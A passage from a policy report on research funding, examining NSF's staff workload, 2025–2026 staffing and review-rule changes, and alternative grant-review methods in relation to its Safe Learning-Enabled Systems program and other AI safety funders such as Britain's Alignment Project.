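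For SLES, the larger risk was probably that reviewers would be unfamiliar with the kind of work proposed. A verification expert, used to precise guarantees, might find an interpretability proposal vague even if an alignment researcher would consider it routine. The expert would have had good grounds for a low score, because the solicitation required evidence that a system meets a stated safety property. NSF could check its records for this effect by comparing how verification experts and alignment researchers rated the same proposals. The donors could not easily have done so because the reviews they saw did not name the reviewers.

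## Program officers' workload and NSF's staffing since 2025

SLES gave NSF's program officers years of work, compared with a few days for each reviewer. NSF listed four program officers, from three divisions, who presumably had other programs to run. The agency has since lost about a third of its staff, so it has much less time for a program of this size.

### What one competition costs in staff time

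Before any proposals arrived, staff had to negotiate with the donors, which reportedly took a year, agree on a solicitation across three divisions and get it cleared. Then they held a webinar and answered applicants' questions. After the deadline, they checked the proposals, found reviewers without conflicts of interest, ran the panels and wrote up every decision, including rejections. For three or four years after the awards, someone has to read the projects' annual reports and organize the yearly meeting of principal investigators.

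NSF's *Annual Performance Plan and Report* lists program workload among the measures that the agency's leaders were to discuss every quarter, so NSF can probably work out how much staff time SLES took. The estimate below is much rougher. It assumes 60 competing projects with 4.2 reviews each, and 11 awards, eight lasting three years and three lasting four. The hours for each task are guesses.

| Task | Assumption | Hours |
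|---|---|---|
| Negotiating, drafting and clearing the solicitation | 400 hours, split between two rounds | 200 |
| Webinar and applicants' questions | – | 60 |
| Checking proposals | 60 × half an hour | 30 |
| Recruiting 32 reviewers and assigning proposals | 96 invitations × half an hour, plus an hour per proposal | 108 |
| Running panels | 4 panels × 2 days × 2 officers × 8 hours | 128 |
| Reading proposals and writing up decisions | 60 × 5 hours | 300 |
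| Preparing awards | 11 × 8 hours | 88 |
| Overseeing awards | 36 project-years × 10 hours | 360 |
| Total | | 1,274 |

The staff time for the round is about 70% of one person's working year, which is not much for giving out $10.9 million. Each proposal takes about 9 hours and each award another 41. Staff would spend the remaining 260 hours regardless of how many teams applied.

A rough check against agency-wide figures suggests that the guessed rates in the table are not wildly off. *NSF faces radical shake-up as officials abolish its 37 divisions* (Mervis, 2025) reports that NSF had hundreds of program officers. If there were 500 in 2023, each handled about 77 proposals and 22 new awards that year. At the rates in the table, that work would take about 1,600 hours, or most of a working year, not counting time for writing solicitations or going to meetings.

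Small programs take more staff time per award because the fixed hours of negotiating and drafting are spread over fewer projects. If a donor paid for a single competition on deceptive language models, and NSF received 15 proposals and made three awards, staff would spend about 240 hours per award, twice as many as in SLES.

### From deadline to award

NSF announced the first SLES awards 158 days after the deadline. It paid for the round from its 2023 budget, and it normally commits a year's money by September 30, so the program officers had probably made their choices by late August or September, three to four months after the deadline.

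NSF used to meet its six-month goal for most proposals. In fiscal 2003, it processed 77% of proposals within six months, against a target of 70%. It handled 40,075 proposals that year, about as many as in 2024. *NSB Receives Update on NSF Restructuring and Changes to Merit Review* (Cobb, 2026) reports that in February 2026, NSF's managers said they wanted to give 75% of applicants a decision within six months, slightly below the 2003 rate.

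Some applicants have been waiting much longer. *NSF Is Making Fewer Grants, Threatening the Future of Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, 2026) cites an official at one university who said that its proposals under review had been waiting 207 days on average, and that those NSF selected for awards had waited 395 days. These figures cover all fields at that university and include the 43-day government shutdown in late 2025. But a wait of 395 days would have badly damaged a program like SLES. Its second deadline came 235 days after its first, so the second round would have closed months before anyone knew who had won the first. Rejected teams would have had to reapply without reviews to learn from, and there would have been no awards for the donors to look at.

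### Staff losses and the new structure

Eos (2026) reported that Micah Cheatham, NSF's chief management officer, told the National Science Board on February 25, 2026 that the agency had about 1,300 people on its payroll, which he called "too low". That was 35% fewer than a year earlier, according to Inside Higher Ed's *NSF Plans to Boost Staffing, Halve Grant Solicitations*. Cheatham said almost all of the reduction came from voluntary departures, mainly through a program that let staff take paid leave before resigning or retiring. In a July 2025 letter, however, NSF employees had blamed departures on uncertain funding, fear of retaliation and unstable jobs.

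A 35% cut that left 1,300 people implies that NSF had about 2,000 in February 2025. Eos also reports a much smaller loss of 18.3% between September 2024 and October 2025. The smaller figure may leave out rotators, who are not federal employees and whose numbers NSF cut sharply.

A 35% staff cut leaves each remaining employee with 54% more proposals if the total number of proposals stays the same. If NSF had 500 program officers and lost them at the same rate as other staff, the remaining 325 would each have had 134 proposals and 26 new awards in a year like 2025. At the rates in the table, that is about 2,300 hours of work, or nearly 45 hours a week with no holidays. NSF had to reduce either the number of proposals or the time spent on each, and it has tried to do both.

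#### Fewer rotators

In October 2024, rotators held 18 of NSF's 36 division director posts and six of its eight assistant director posts, according to an Inspector General's report described in *NSF Elevates Career Staff to Lead Directorates* (Zhang, 2026). The Inspector General objected because government guidance bars people who are not federal employees from supervising those who are. NSF has since put career staff in charge. Littman, who headed a division while on leave from Brown, could not hold the same kind of job today.

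NSF also planned to cut the number of rotators from nearly 400 to about 70. The cut may be smaller, because NSF plans for the equivalent of 150 full-time rotators in its 2027 budget request, down from 287 in its 2025 plan.

The cut in rotators could hurt a safety program more than the overall loss of staff. Few career officials are likely to have followed alignment research closely, and borrowing a researcher for two years is the easiest way for NSF to bring in someone who has. NSF could still make such an appointment, because AI is on the list of priorities for the remaining rotators.

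#### Divisions replaced by sections

In May 2025, NSF told staff that it was abolishing all 37 of its divisions, including the three that shared SLES, and sections have since replaced them. A division director's approval used to be the last scientific step for all but the biggest grants. Mervis reported that under the new structure, another body would check that proposals complied with a presidential directive on diversity programs, even after a division director had approved them.

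Cheatham presented the reorganization as a way to speed up decisions. The number of management layers between most employees and the heads of the agency fell from five in early 2025 to three a year later. Whether decisions became faster overall depends on how long the added checks take, and Agarwal's figures are discouraging.

#### Half as many solicitations

At the February meeting, Cheatham also said NSF would cut its solicitations from more than 200 to 100 or fewer. He argued that this would save staff time and spare applicants from working out which of the agency's "pigeonholes" they fit into. The estimate for SLES supports his point about staff time, since every solicitation takes a few hundred hours before anyone applies. Dorota Grejner-Brzezińska, an engineer on the Board, asked whether fewer solicitations would mean fewer scientists receiving awards. Brian Stone, the agency's acting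 head, answered that the new solicitations would be broader.

Stone's answer is reasonable for researchers in established fields, who can compete under a broad call. It is less reassuring for a donor, because SLES got machine-learning researchers to write about safety by requiring it, and a broad call would let them choose the subject.

#### Leadership and rehiring

NSF has had no permanent director since Panchanathan resigned in April 2025. The White House nominated Jim O'Neill, a technology investor and former health official, in March 2026, but Stone was still doing the job in September.

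In April 2026, the White House dismissed every member of the National Science Board. Two months earlier, Cheatham had told the Board that its report on merit review would guide NSF's reforms. A $20 million program is too small to need much of the Board's attention, but Board members were among the few people who could question NSF's managers in public, as Grejner-Brzezińska had done.

Cheatham said in February that NSF was seeking permission to hire, but did not say how many people. The agency's plans allow for only a small recovery in staffing. The 2027 budget request would pay for 1,458 full-time equivalents, 22% below the 2025 plan. NSF's operating account, which pays its federal staff, fell from $448 million in 2025 to $355 million in 2026, though part of that drop came from moving computer costs to another account.

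### The December 2025 review rules

NSF changed its review rules on December 1, 2025, a week before it restarted the panels that the shutdown had interrupted. The memo to staff, NSF (2025), affects a proposal at almost every step:

1. Program officers must return proposals that break the rules, using automated tools to find them. They can also return a complete proposal if it describes the research too vaguely for anyone to judge.
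2. A proposal that goes to review needs two reviews instead of three. Officers could already make do with two, but they had to justify it in writing.
3. If an officer asks for outside reviews and cannot get two, an NSF employee can write one of them. That employee can be the officer who is handling the proposal.
4. Panel discussion is optional. Officers can reject a proposal with low scores or recommend one with strong reviews without a discussion, and panelists can no longer insist on one.
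5. When a panel does discuss a proposal, its written summary should usually be three to five sentences long.
6. Officers should negotiate with winners only when they need to. They can no longer trim every budget by a fixed percentage to fund more projects.

Centers and other very large investments can be exceptions. NSF also stopped requiring external review for conferences and workshops that cost up to $200,000, though its chief science officer must still give final approval to the awards.

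NSF's reasons were mostly practical. It had fewer staff, a backlog from the shutdown, and a September 30 target for committing as much of its 2026 budget as possible. It also argued that program officers generally know enough to make a recommendation without three reviews. The ideas came from an August 2025 survey of its own staff, which suggests that political appointees did not simply impose them. The leaders of the agency's technology directorate told researchers in a year-end letter, NSF (2025), that the broader aim was to encourage more innovative and interdisciplinary proposals.

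Critics told reporters that the changes might make NSF worse at picking the best proposals (McKenzie 2026, *FYI science policy briefs*). The size of the effect depends on how often officers stop at two reviews. They used to collect more than the minimum. NSF's *FY 2021 Merit Review Digest* (2023) gives an average of 3.8 reviewers for proposals that went only to a panel and 4.8 for those that also had ad hoc reviews. But NSF now encourages officers to arrange only the review needed to get two outside opinions, so many will probably stop there.

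For a first SLES round with 60 projects, the new minimum would cut reviews from about 250 to 120 and reviewers from 32 to 15. That would ease the shortage of alignment specialists, but it would also make each decision depend more on luck, because an average of two ratings is less reliable than an average of four.

The bigger change is that program officers have more power, since they can now supply one of two reviews and then recommend the award. An officer who understood alignment could use that power to fund an unusual project that a panel of verification experts would have turned down, such as the imaginary study of deceptive models. But there would be fewer outside experts to correct the mistakes of an officer who didn't understand it. The case for the new rules therefore depends on officers' expertise, and NSF has been cutting the number of rotators who supplied much of it.

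Under the rules, the SLES donors would also have had only two reviews and a five-sentence summary to read, so they would have learned much less about why a project won or lost.

### Where the money went in 2026

NSF's budget for fiscal 2026 was only about 3% smaller than the year before, according to Physics Today's *The shrinking NSF support for the physical sciences* (2026). The number of new grants fell much further. Quinn reported that NSF had made 6,200 by September 17, compared with 8,600 at the same point in 2025 and more than 10,000 in each of the four years before that. The 2026 total was slightly above the 6,100 that NSF's internal figures had indicated in August. People inside the agency said it had essentially finished making grants for the year.

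Awards also fell in CISE, the part of NSF that ran SLES. CISE had made 474 awards by July 5, 43% fewer than its 2021–2024 average of 838 by that date.

NSF's spokesperson told Physics Today that the agency was concentrating on longer and larger awards, and that the shutdown had affected its timing. At a June hearing, Republicans on the House Science Committee said total funding was in line with earlier years, according to *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF* (Zhang, 2026). Larger awards can't explain the whole drop in awards, though. Making fewer, larger grants would have left total funding about the same, but by mid-September NSF had committed $6.3 billion, 22% less than the $8.1 billion it had committed a year earlier.

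Much of the missing money was in the central account that the core programs could not use. Most of that account's $1 billion was for a project called Grand Research Challenges, in fields such as advanced materials and AI, according to an NSF employee cited in a summary of a Nature report. NSF has two years to spend its appropriation, so it can use the rest through September 2027, but it has traditionally committed the money within the first year.

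In June, managers cut program budgets that were already partly spent. Van Deelen (2026) reported that one unit in the mathematical and physical sciences lost 30% from its 2025 level of $260 million, and that biology lost $200 million. Program managers in the first unit were told in a memo to withdraw awards they had already recommended and not to tell the researchers. For a donor, this may be the most worrying event of the year, because a project can pass review, win a program officer's recommendation and still lose its funding for reasons unrelated to its quality.

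Congress had instructed NSF not to cut any directorate by more than 5% from its 2024 level. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, compared NSF's current plan with 2024, when the research account was exactly the same size. The six traditional research directorates, including CISE, lost a combined 16%, and each lost more than 5%. The technology directorate gained 46%, which accounts for only about a third of what the others lost.

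#### X-Labs and the August notices

NSF employees suspected that the June cuts were meant to free money for X-Labs, a $1.5 billion NSF initiative announced the month before. NSF planned to give perhaps six teams up to $300 million each over six years, according to Science's *NSF Slashes Research Programs to Support New Tech Initiative, Insiders Say*. The teams are independent of university departments and receive money under special contracts as they reach agreed milestones. NSF has not confirmed where the money comes from.

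The initiative could easily fund safety research. In September, NSF invited proposals for an X-Lab on AI for physical systems, the area in which most SLES projects worked. But an X-Lab is too large for a professor with two students to run. A team can receive $10 million to $50 million a year, so even the smallest X-Lab would cost as much each year as NSF planned to spend on a whole round of SLES.

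On August 17, NSF released 12 notices offering researchers over $1.5 billion for basic research, separate from the X-Labs money. Researchers can request up to five years of support where the science justifies it, or short grants to test an idea quickly. NSF also plans to experiment with proposal formats and review methods. The average notice offers about $125 million, more than six times the entire SLES budget. NSF still plans to make over 30% fewer grants than before in most of the mathematical and physical sciences.

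### Could NSF launch SLES today?

NSF could still accept a gift the size of Open Philanthropy's $5 million, since its budget includes $40 million a year for donations in 2025, 2026 and 2027. AI is one of the agency's two highest-priority fields, and the creation of AI Forge in 2026 shows that it still considers the safety of AI models a suitable subject.

A separate solicitation seems unlikely, however. Managers who want to halve the number of solicitations would need a good reason to add one that funds only nine awards a year, especially when it requires months of negotiation with a donor. They might make an exception if a donor offered much more than $5 million or if the White House wanted the program.

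A more realistic plan would be for the donor to pay for extra safety projects under one of the broad notices. Applicants would submit ordinary proposals, and program officers would use the donor's money for those on an agreed list of subjects. NSF would save most of the fixed 260 hours per round, and the donor could avoid a year of negotiation. But the donor would lose most of what made SLES a safety program, including the four required sections, the exclusions and the extra review criteria. Without a special call, alignment researchers might not notice that the money existed.

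The donor should also expect NSF to contribute less. In 2023, the agency apparently added three dollars for every dollar donated. CISE has since had to reduce its own awards, and the June cuts show that NSF can withdraw money partway through a year. The donated money is probably safer, because NSF budgets for it separately from its annual appropriation. If NSF only matched the donation dollar for dollar, at least half of the funded research would have to be relevant for the donor to do as well as with direct grants. By a narrow definition of relevance, far less than half of the research SLES funded was relevant.

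## Past funding surges and trials of other review methods

The US economic stimulus of 2009 showed two ways for a science agency to spend a large sum quickly. Congress gave NSF $3.0 billion and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) $10.4 billion. NSF spent most of its research money on proposals it already had. NIH also funded some proposals it already had, but it opened a new competition as well, the Challenge Grants, for which it received more than 20,000 applications and eventually made 840 awards.

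### NSF funded its queue

The stimulus raised NSF's budget by about half in one year. Of this money, $400 million went to construction and $100 million to education, and NSF set aside $500 million for new competitions for research instruments and facilities. The remaining $2 billion was for ordinary research. NSF planned to spend most of it on proposals it had already received, according to its *American Recovery and Reinvestment Act (Recovery Act) Frequently Asked Questions*. The agency had already arranged reviews for most of these proposals, so it did not expect to give reviewers much more work.

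NSF said in March 2009 that it had already reviewed at least $2 billion worth of highly rated proposals that its regular budget could not cover.

NSF had made 4,599 research awards with stimulus money by the end of September, according to its *American Recovery and Reinvestment Act of 2009*. It received 45,228 proposals that year, only about 5% more than its recent average, but its funding rate rose from 25% to 32%. Without the stimulus awards, the rate would have been about 22%.

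Only 318 of the 4,599 awards (7%) reversed a rejection. Program officers could reconsider a proposal they had declined since October 2008 if it had strong reviews and they had turned it down for lack of money. Most of the other proposals were presumably still awaiting a decision when the money arrived, so NSF funded proposals further down the lists that its panels were producing anyway.

### NIH opened a new competition

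NIH planned to spend at least $200 million on 200 or more Challenge Grants, in 15 broad areas of health research. Applications were due on April 27, 2009, and NIH had to make the awards by the end of September. NIH's Center for Scientific Review received about 21,000 applications, more than it usually handled in a review round, and had half the usual time to review them, according to its *Challenge Grant Applications Challenge CSR*.

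The center recruited more than 18,000 extra reviewers. Specialists first wrote reviews by mail, and then about 30 panels judged the applications' overall significance. Each application was to receive critiques from three reviewers, according to NIH (2009). For 20,000 applications, that comes to 60,000 critiques, or about 71 per award. If each critique took seven hours, the average for an NSF review, reviewers spent about 500 hours per award.

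NIH spent $389 million on Challenge Grants in fiscal 2009, well above its minimum, but funded only about 4% of applicants.

NIH's other new competition, the Grand Opportunity grants for larger projects, went more smoothly. NIH made 376 awards worth $625 million from just over 2,000 applications. It gave out 60% more money than in the Challenge Grants, with about a tenth of the applications. Large grants discourage casual applicants, but they also exclude researchers who need only a modest sum.

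The two agencies differ in many ways, so the best comparison is within NIH. By April 2010, NIH had awarded nearly $2.7 billion to 4,044 applications that reviewers had already assessed but it had not funded, according to *Awarding Process, Awarding Criteria, and Characteristics of Extramural Grants* (2010), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Three NIH institutes that had been funding applications down to the 12th, 15th and 16th percentiles extended their cutoffs to the 25th. Staff cut many four-year plans to two years, but reviewers did not have to score the applications again.

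### What happens when the money runs out

Grants from a funding surge end at about the same time, and their holders then apply for more. NIH officials called the likely drop in success rates a "cliff effect". NSF worried that its funding rate would fall sharply in 2012, since about 40% of its awards last three years. It used stimulus money for more four- and five-year grants, which spread out the renewal requests. It also paid for more of its regular grants in full upfront to free up money in later budgets.

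A donor to a safety program would face the same problem on a smaller scale. If the money lasts only two rounds, a professor who hires students to work on safety may have to move them to another subject when the grant ends.

### Which case would a safety program resemble?

SLES resembled the Challenge Grants more than NSF's stimulus spending because it was a new call on a new subject, so every proposal needed fresh reviews. The first round took 210 to 311 reviews for 11 awards, or 19 to 28 per award. That is far fewer than NIH needed, mainly because SLES probably funded a much larger share of its applicants.

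NIH could cope because biomedicine is a very large field, so it could give each of its 18,000 extra reviewers only three or four critiques to write. A call devoted to alignment could not spread the reviews as widely, because it would have only a few hundred specialists to draw on and many of them would be applicants.

After the first SLES round, though, NSF had a small queue of proposals it had reviewed but not funded. If the donors had doubled their contribution in September 2023, program officers could have funded any of these that were good enough without commissioning new reviews. A donor could prepare for this situation by promising extra money in advance, to be released only if a panel finds more good projects than the budget covers.

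Review systems can also face a surge without any new money. During the 2025 government shutdown, NIH canceled more than 370 meetings that were to review more than 24,000 applications. Reed (2025), the acting head of its review center, said NIH would reschedule the meetings and still hold three full rounds of review that fiscal year. A small safety program would have to compete with such a backlog for reviewers' time.

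### Removing deadlines

NSF has cut applications most sharply by abolishing deadlines. A small program for geoscience instruments tried this in 2012. Four more geoscience programs followed in 2015, and their proposals fell 59%, from 804 to 327 a year, according to the Geological Society's *Kill the deadline*. When researchers complained that deadlines motivated them, Alex Isern, who ran the section, replied that they could now treat any day of the year as a deadline.

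*Understanding the Use and Potential Effects of a No-Deadlines Approach* (Fox, Chandler and colleagues, 2022), a report for NSF, reviewed nine internal studies of programs that had dropped proposal deadlines. Proposals fell by 35% to 63% in the studies that measured the decline. The 35% comes from one part of NSF's cybersecurity program, where proposals fell from 31 to 20, so a few teams' decisions could have changed the percentage a lot.

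Isern's section thought it had lost mainly weak, rushed proposals. Later results were mixed. The share of engineering proposals in the lowest category fell from 35% to 30%, but the share of biology proposals rated "very good to excellent" also fell, from about 29% to 22%, and the share of proposals with the worst ratings in the cybersecurity program rose from 6% to 14%.

None of the nine studies can show that removing deadlines caused these changes, because they mostly compared the same program before and after. Fesler and Fox (2022), in *No-Deadlines Synthetic Control and Exploratory Outcomes Analysis*, used a better method on NSF's Arctic and Antarctic programs. They compared each polar program with a mix of several geoscience programs that had kept their deadlines, weighted to closely track the polar program in earlier years. After the change, the polar programs received 123 to 128 fewer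 proposals than predicted from the mixes, and a smaller share of their proposals got poor ratings. But Fesler and Fox chose these two programs partly because the method fitted them well, and they did not test whether the differences could be due to chance.

Funding rates usually rise when fewer people apply for the same money. Fox and colleagues report that the rate rose from about 16% to 33% in one biology division but by only one percentage point in another. According to FASEB, the rate for the whole biology directorate stayed at about 20%.

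For a field with few experts, the main attraction of accepting proposals without a deadline is that applicants can also review. A specialist can apply in March and review other people's proposals in October, whereas a single deadline makes nearly every specialist who applies unavailable when NSF needs reviewers. Under NASA's rules, reviewers join a rolling panel for a set period once their own proposals are no longer under consideration, and they cannot submit to the program again until four months after they leave.

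Having no deadline may bring in fewer newcomers, whom a new field needs. Fox and colleagues found good evidence that people finish more tasks when they have a deadline, although the tasks in those studies were much simpler than writing a proposal. Without a deadline, an alignment researcher will probably still apply, but a roboticist who is mildly curious about safety may keep putting it off. The donors hoped to reach people like that roboticist through NSF. A program could reasonably start with a deadline to attract attention and drop it after a round or two.

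NSF is still expanding the practice. NSF's *Geosciences Research* (2026), a broad call that replaced several separate ones, accepts proposals at any time.

### Short preliminary proposals

In 2011, NSF announced a two-stage proposal process for two of its biology divisions. Researchers could submit up to two four-page preliminary proposals in January, and NSF invited some of them to write a full 15-page proposal later in the year. It also cut the rounds from two a year to one. Mole's *A Funding Reboot* reports that more than 550 ecologists and evolutionary biologists signed a letter of protest. They said the process slowed science, hindered collaboration and put young faculty at risk. Under a yearly cycle, an assistant professor whose proposal is rejected loses a year before a tenure decision.

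Biology then moved to full proposals with no deadline in 2018, as NSF announced in *Implementation of "No-Deadline," Full-proposal Submission Process for Most Programs*. Some programs made both changes at once, so their later figures can't show the effect of each change separately.

Suppose 60 teams apply and three reviewers read each proposal. If every team submits a 15-page full proposal, the reviewers read a total of 60 × 3 × 15 = 2,700 pages. If the teams first submit 4-page preliminary proposals and only 20 are invited to submit full ones, the reviewers read 60 × 3 × 4 = 720 pages and then 20 × 3 × 15 = 900, for a total of 1,620. That is 40% less reading, although the number of separate reviews rises from 180 to 240.

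But short proposals may not produce the same winners. In an NSF trial, applicants submitted two-page synopses without names or institutions alongside their normal proposals. One panel read the synopses and another read the full versions, and the ratings were "quite different", according to *Does NSF know how to design an experiment?* The trial both shortened the proposals and hid the applicants' identities, so either change could have caused the difference.

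For alignment, the process would save the most specialist time if generalists reviewed the preliminary proposals and specialists read only the full ones. But generalists could then reject an unusual idea before anyone who understood it had seen it. Having one specialist read each four-page preliminary proposal would reduce that risk and take little extra time.

### Review by fellow applicants

The astronomer Michael Merrifield and the mathematician Donald Saari proposed in 2009 that applicants for telescope time review one another's applications. NSF tried this in 2013 in an engineering program on sensors. It received 131 proposals, and each lead researcher had to review seven other proposals. To discourage applicants from marking down their rivals, NSF slightly raised the ranking of an applicant'sAproposal if their judgments matched the group's.

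The method's main advantage is that the number of reviewers grows with the number of proposals. Applicants must agree to review, so twice as many applicants can write twice as many reviews, and the system can't run short of reviewers.

Observatories have made more use of review by fellow applicants. Kerzendorf, Patat and colleagues (2020) tested it at the European Southern Observatory and found that applicants agreed with one another about as well as members of an ordinary panel do. ALMA, a radio observatory in Chile, has used the method for most of its proposals since 2021, with each reviewer reading ten. But a request for a few hours of observing time is much shorter than an NSF proposal, and a rival learns less from reading it.

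The method would suit a competition entirely about alignment, where the applicants are the experts, but it would have worked badly for SLES. Roboticists and control theorists would have written most of the reviews of a project on deceptive language models, and the bonus for agreeing with the group would have penalized a lone reviewer who saw the project's value.

### Partial lotteries

In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the weak proposals and the funder picks winners at random from the rest. New Zealand had started using one for science grants by 2016, according to *Peer review system for awarding NIH grants is flawed, researchers say* (2016). The country's Health Research Council uses the method for its Explorer Grants, which are small awards of NZ$150,000. Reviewers decide only whether an idea is workable and could transform its field. In a survey of applicants by Liu and colleagues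 (2020), 63% accepted a lottery for these grants, though fewer wanted it for other types of grant.

A lottery spares panels long arguments about proposals they can't reliably rank, but it doesn't save much initial reading, because someone still has to judge every proposal. It also favors whatever kind of project is most common among those that qualify. If 30 of 40 qualifying proposals are about robots and vehicles, about three-quarters of the winners will be too. A donor who cares about alignment would have to make relevance part of the qualifying standard or hold a separate draw for alignment projects.

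### Caps on applications

NIH has limited each lead researcher to six applications a year since September 2025. The agency set the limit after finding that some researchers had submitted more than 40 applications in a single round, apparently with the help of AI. Few researchers had submitted more than six a year, so the cap stops extreme cases but has little effect on the total number of applications.

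Even a limit as strict as SLES's can't stop a surge that comes from many people. A safety program would do better to limit how many projects each person can lead and let specialists advise as many as they like.

### AI in proposal review

NIH banned reviewers from using generative AI in June 2023. That December, NSF told its reviewers not to upload any part of a proposal to AI tools that the agency had not approved. Both agencies wanted to protect applicants' unpublished ideas. An agency could largely do that by running a model on its own computers.

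Some of the most informative recent tests come from AI conferences, which many potential SLES reviewers attend. At one of the largest, ICLR 2025, Thakkar and colleagues randomly chose reviewers to receive AI feedback on vague or mistaken comments in their reviews, and 27% of those who received it revised their reviews. Another conference, AAAI-26, added an AI-written review without a score to the human reviews of its papers. These tests involved finished papers, which are easier to check than plans for research that hasn't been done.

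The Spanish foundation "la Caixa" has piloted the use of AI to screen grant applications (Carbonell Cortés et al., 2024). Models trained on past applications flagged those unlikely to succeed, and human experts checked the flagged ones before rejecting them. This is a sensible way to save time in an established field, but in a new field, a model trained on past decisions could learn to reject work for being unfamiliar.

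Finding reviewers is a safer way AI could help a safety program. Software can search papers and online forums for specialists whom a program officer would miss, and check their co-authors for conflicts of interest. Kerzendorf and colleagues used an early version of this idea in their observatory test, matching proposals to reviewers by analyzing the reviewers' publications.

The trials NSF plans under its August 2026 calls will also cover funding speed, according to ExecutiveGov. In *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, Stone (2026) promised that the agency would get better at measuring how it evaluates research. If NSF randomly assigns proposals to different methods and publishes the results, the trials could be much more useful than its before-and-after studies of deadlines.

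### How competition can waste the money

Reviewing is only part of the cost of a competition. Applicants spend much more time writing proposals, and Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest Models Highlight Inherent Inefficiencies of Scientific Funding Competitions*, used economic theory to estimate how much of a program's value this can destroy. Their model works roughly as follows:

1. Each researcher has an idea and knows how valuable it is.
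2. The funder can't see that value directly, so it ranks the written proposals and funds the best.
3. Researchers can improve their chances by working harder on their proposals, but this takes time away from research.
4. All of them keep adding effort until any more would cost them more than the better chance is worth.

In a simplified example, 100 teams have projects worth $10,000, $20,000, $30,000 and so on up to $1 million, and reviewers rank proposals purely by the effort put into them. If the funder makes 20 awards, the best losing team has a project worth $800,000 and would put in up to that much effort to win. Each of the 20 winners therefore needs about $800,000 of effort to stay ahead. Together they put in about $16 million of effort to win support for science worth $18.1 million.

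| Awards | Value of funded science | Effort spent on proposals | Share of value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $37.8 million | $25 million | 66% |
| 20 | $18.1 million | $16 million | 88% |
| 10 | $9.6 million | $9 million | 94% |

As the number of awards falls, the best unsuccessful applicant becomes almost as good as the winners, and competition uses up nearly all the benefit. Prestige makes this worse. If winning also brings each researcher $100,000 in career benefits, the ten winners in the last row spend $10 million on proposals, which is more than the science is worth.

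A partial lottery reduces the wasted effort. If the funder draws 20 winners from the best 50 proposals, each of those 50 teams has a 40% chance. The 51st team, whose project is worth $500,000, would spend at most $200,000 to get into the draw, so total effort falls to about $10 million. The funded science is worth less, at $15.1 million on average, but the net gain after effort rises from $2.1 million to $5.1 million. A lottery among all 100 teams would do better still in this example, but only because the number of teams is fixed. In practice, an open draw would attract thousands of people with nothing worth funding.

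Researchers spend far less time on proposals than the example implies. Von Hippel and von Hippel (2015) surveyed astronomers and psychologists and found that an average federal proposal took the lead researcher 116 hours and the co-investigators 55. At that rate, 60 SLES teams would have spent about 10,000 hours. At $100 an hour, that time would have been worth about $1 million, or 9% of the first round's awards. Some of the time was also useful, because writing a plan makes a team think the project through. The model is better as a warning about very low funding rates than as an estimate of what SLES wasted.

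Still, 10,000 hours is almost six times as long as reviewers would have spent on the same 60 proposals. A reform that saves reviewers time by asking applicants to write more could easily take up more of researchers' time than it saves.

### Which remedies would help a small field?

The earlier example of an alignment competition with 80 projects shows how much each remedy might help. The competition needed 160 specialist reviews, but the 11 available specialists could complete only 88, at eight each.

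| Method | Specialist reviews needed | Specialist reviews available |
|---|---|---|
| One deadline, full proposals | 160 | 88 |
| No deadline, if proposals fall by half | 80 | about 290 |
| Preliminary stage screened by generalists, 30 teams invited | 60 | at least 88 |
| Each lead researcher reviews seven proposals | 160 | 560 |
| Partial lottery, with one specialist review per proposal | 80 | 88 |

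The preliminary stage also frees specialists on the 50 rejected teams to review the full proposals. The lottery barely eliminates the shortage of reviewers, and only because one specialist rather than two decides whether each proposal qualifies. The example already limits each person to one proposal, which doesn't prevent the shortage.

Removing the deadline looks like the best option for a program devoted to alignment, once researchers know the program exists. Review by fellow applicants would produce even more reviews, but applicants would have to read their rivals' unpublished plans, which is riskier in a field where a few dozen groups work on similar problems. A mixed program like SLES needs these changes less because ad hoc reviewers can handle its few alignment proposals.

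## How other funders have handled calls for AI safety research

The British government has tried one of these remedies, a preliminary stage, in a fund devoted entirely to alignment. The fund received more than 800 applications, probably at least ten times the number of projects that competed in the first SLES round. Coefficient Giving and a fund backed by AI companies have also held calls for safety research. In 2026, NSF itself took a very different approach with AI Forge.

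None of these programs is directly comparable to SLES. They opened one to three years later, while the field was growing quickly (the estimated number of full-time technical safety researchers doubled between 2022 and 2025). They also covered different research, and some accepted applicants from any country.

### Britain's Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, runs the Alignment Project with money from governments, companies and philanthropists. Applicants had 42 days, from July 30 to September 10, 2025, to send an expression of interest, according to *The Alignment Project*, the institute's listing on the British government's grants website. The institute planned to announce a shortlist one week later. Shortlisted teams would then spend four weeks writing a full application with help from a "research sponsor", and would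 hear the result between November 5 and 19.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the 800 or more applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute judged them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team, and shortlisted 101, so about 700 teams learned that they had lost before they had done most of the work. Its staff helped the shortlisted teams improve their budgets, work plans and "theory of change", an account of how the research would lead to the intended benefit. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 won funding. That is at most 7.5% of all applicants, but 59% of those who wrote a full application.

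The institute set its timetable before it knew how many teams would apply. Reading 800 applications in a week means reading about 114 a day. At 20 minutes each, all 800 would take 267 hours, or most of a week for ten people. If each sponsor also spent ten hours helping a shortlisted team, that would add 1,010 hours, about 80% of the estimated staff time for the whole first round of SLES.

The Alignment Project started with just over £15 million. OpenAI, Microsoft and other new partners helped raise the total available for alignment research to £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, or 21% of the total, which is close to the quarter of the SLES budget that Open Philanthropy provided. The first 60 projects received at most £450,000 each on average, since some of the £27 million may be for later rounds. The UK AI Security Institute says grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. It also offers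 winners cloud computing, credits for using commercial models, and an alignment researcher to discuss ideas with.

Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks* lists universities, start-ups, nonprofits and independent teams worldwide as eligible. Small organizations may have found the payment terms difficult, though, because they have to cover salaries before the money arrives. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* states that the institute pays monthly in arrears, and only if the project meets its milestones. Projects also seem to be shorter than SLES projects, which could last three or four years. The institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* includes a question about whether the "four-to-six-month project duration" is a strict limit.

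Some of the institute's winners weaken the case for funding AI safety research through NSF. Supporters hoped NSF would reach established academics whom a foundation would miss. The winners include the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who will apply the economics of incentives and information to controlling AI systems. A British program reached these American professors without NSF's help, although they may have cared that a government was behind it.

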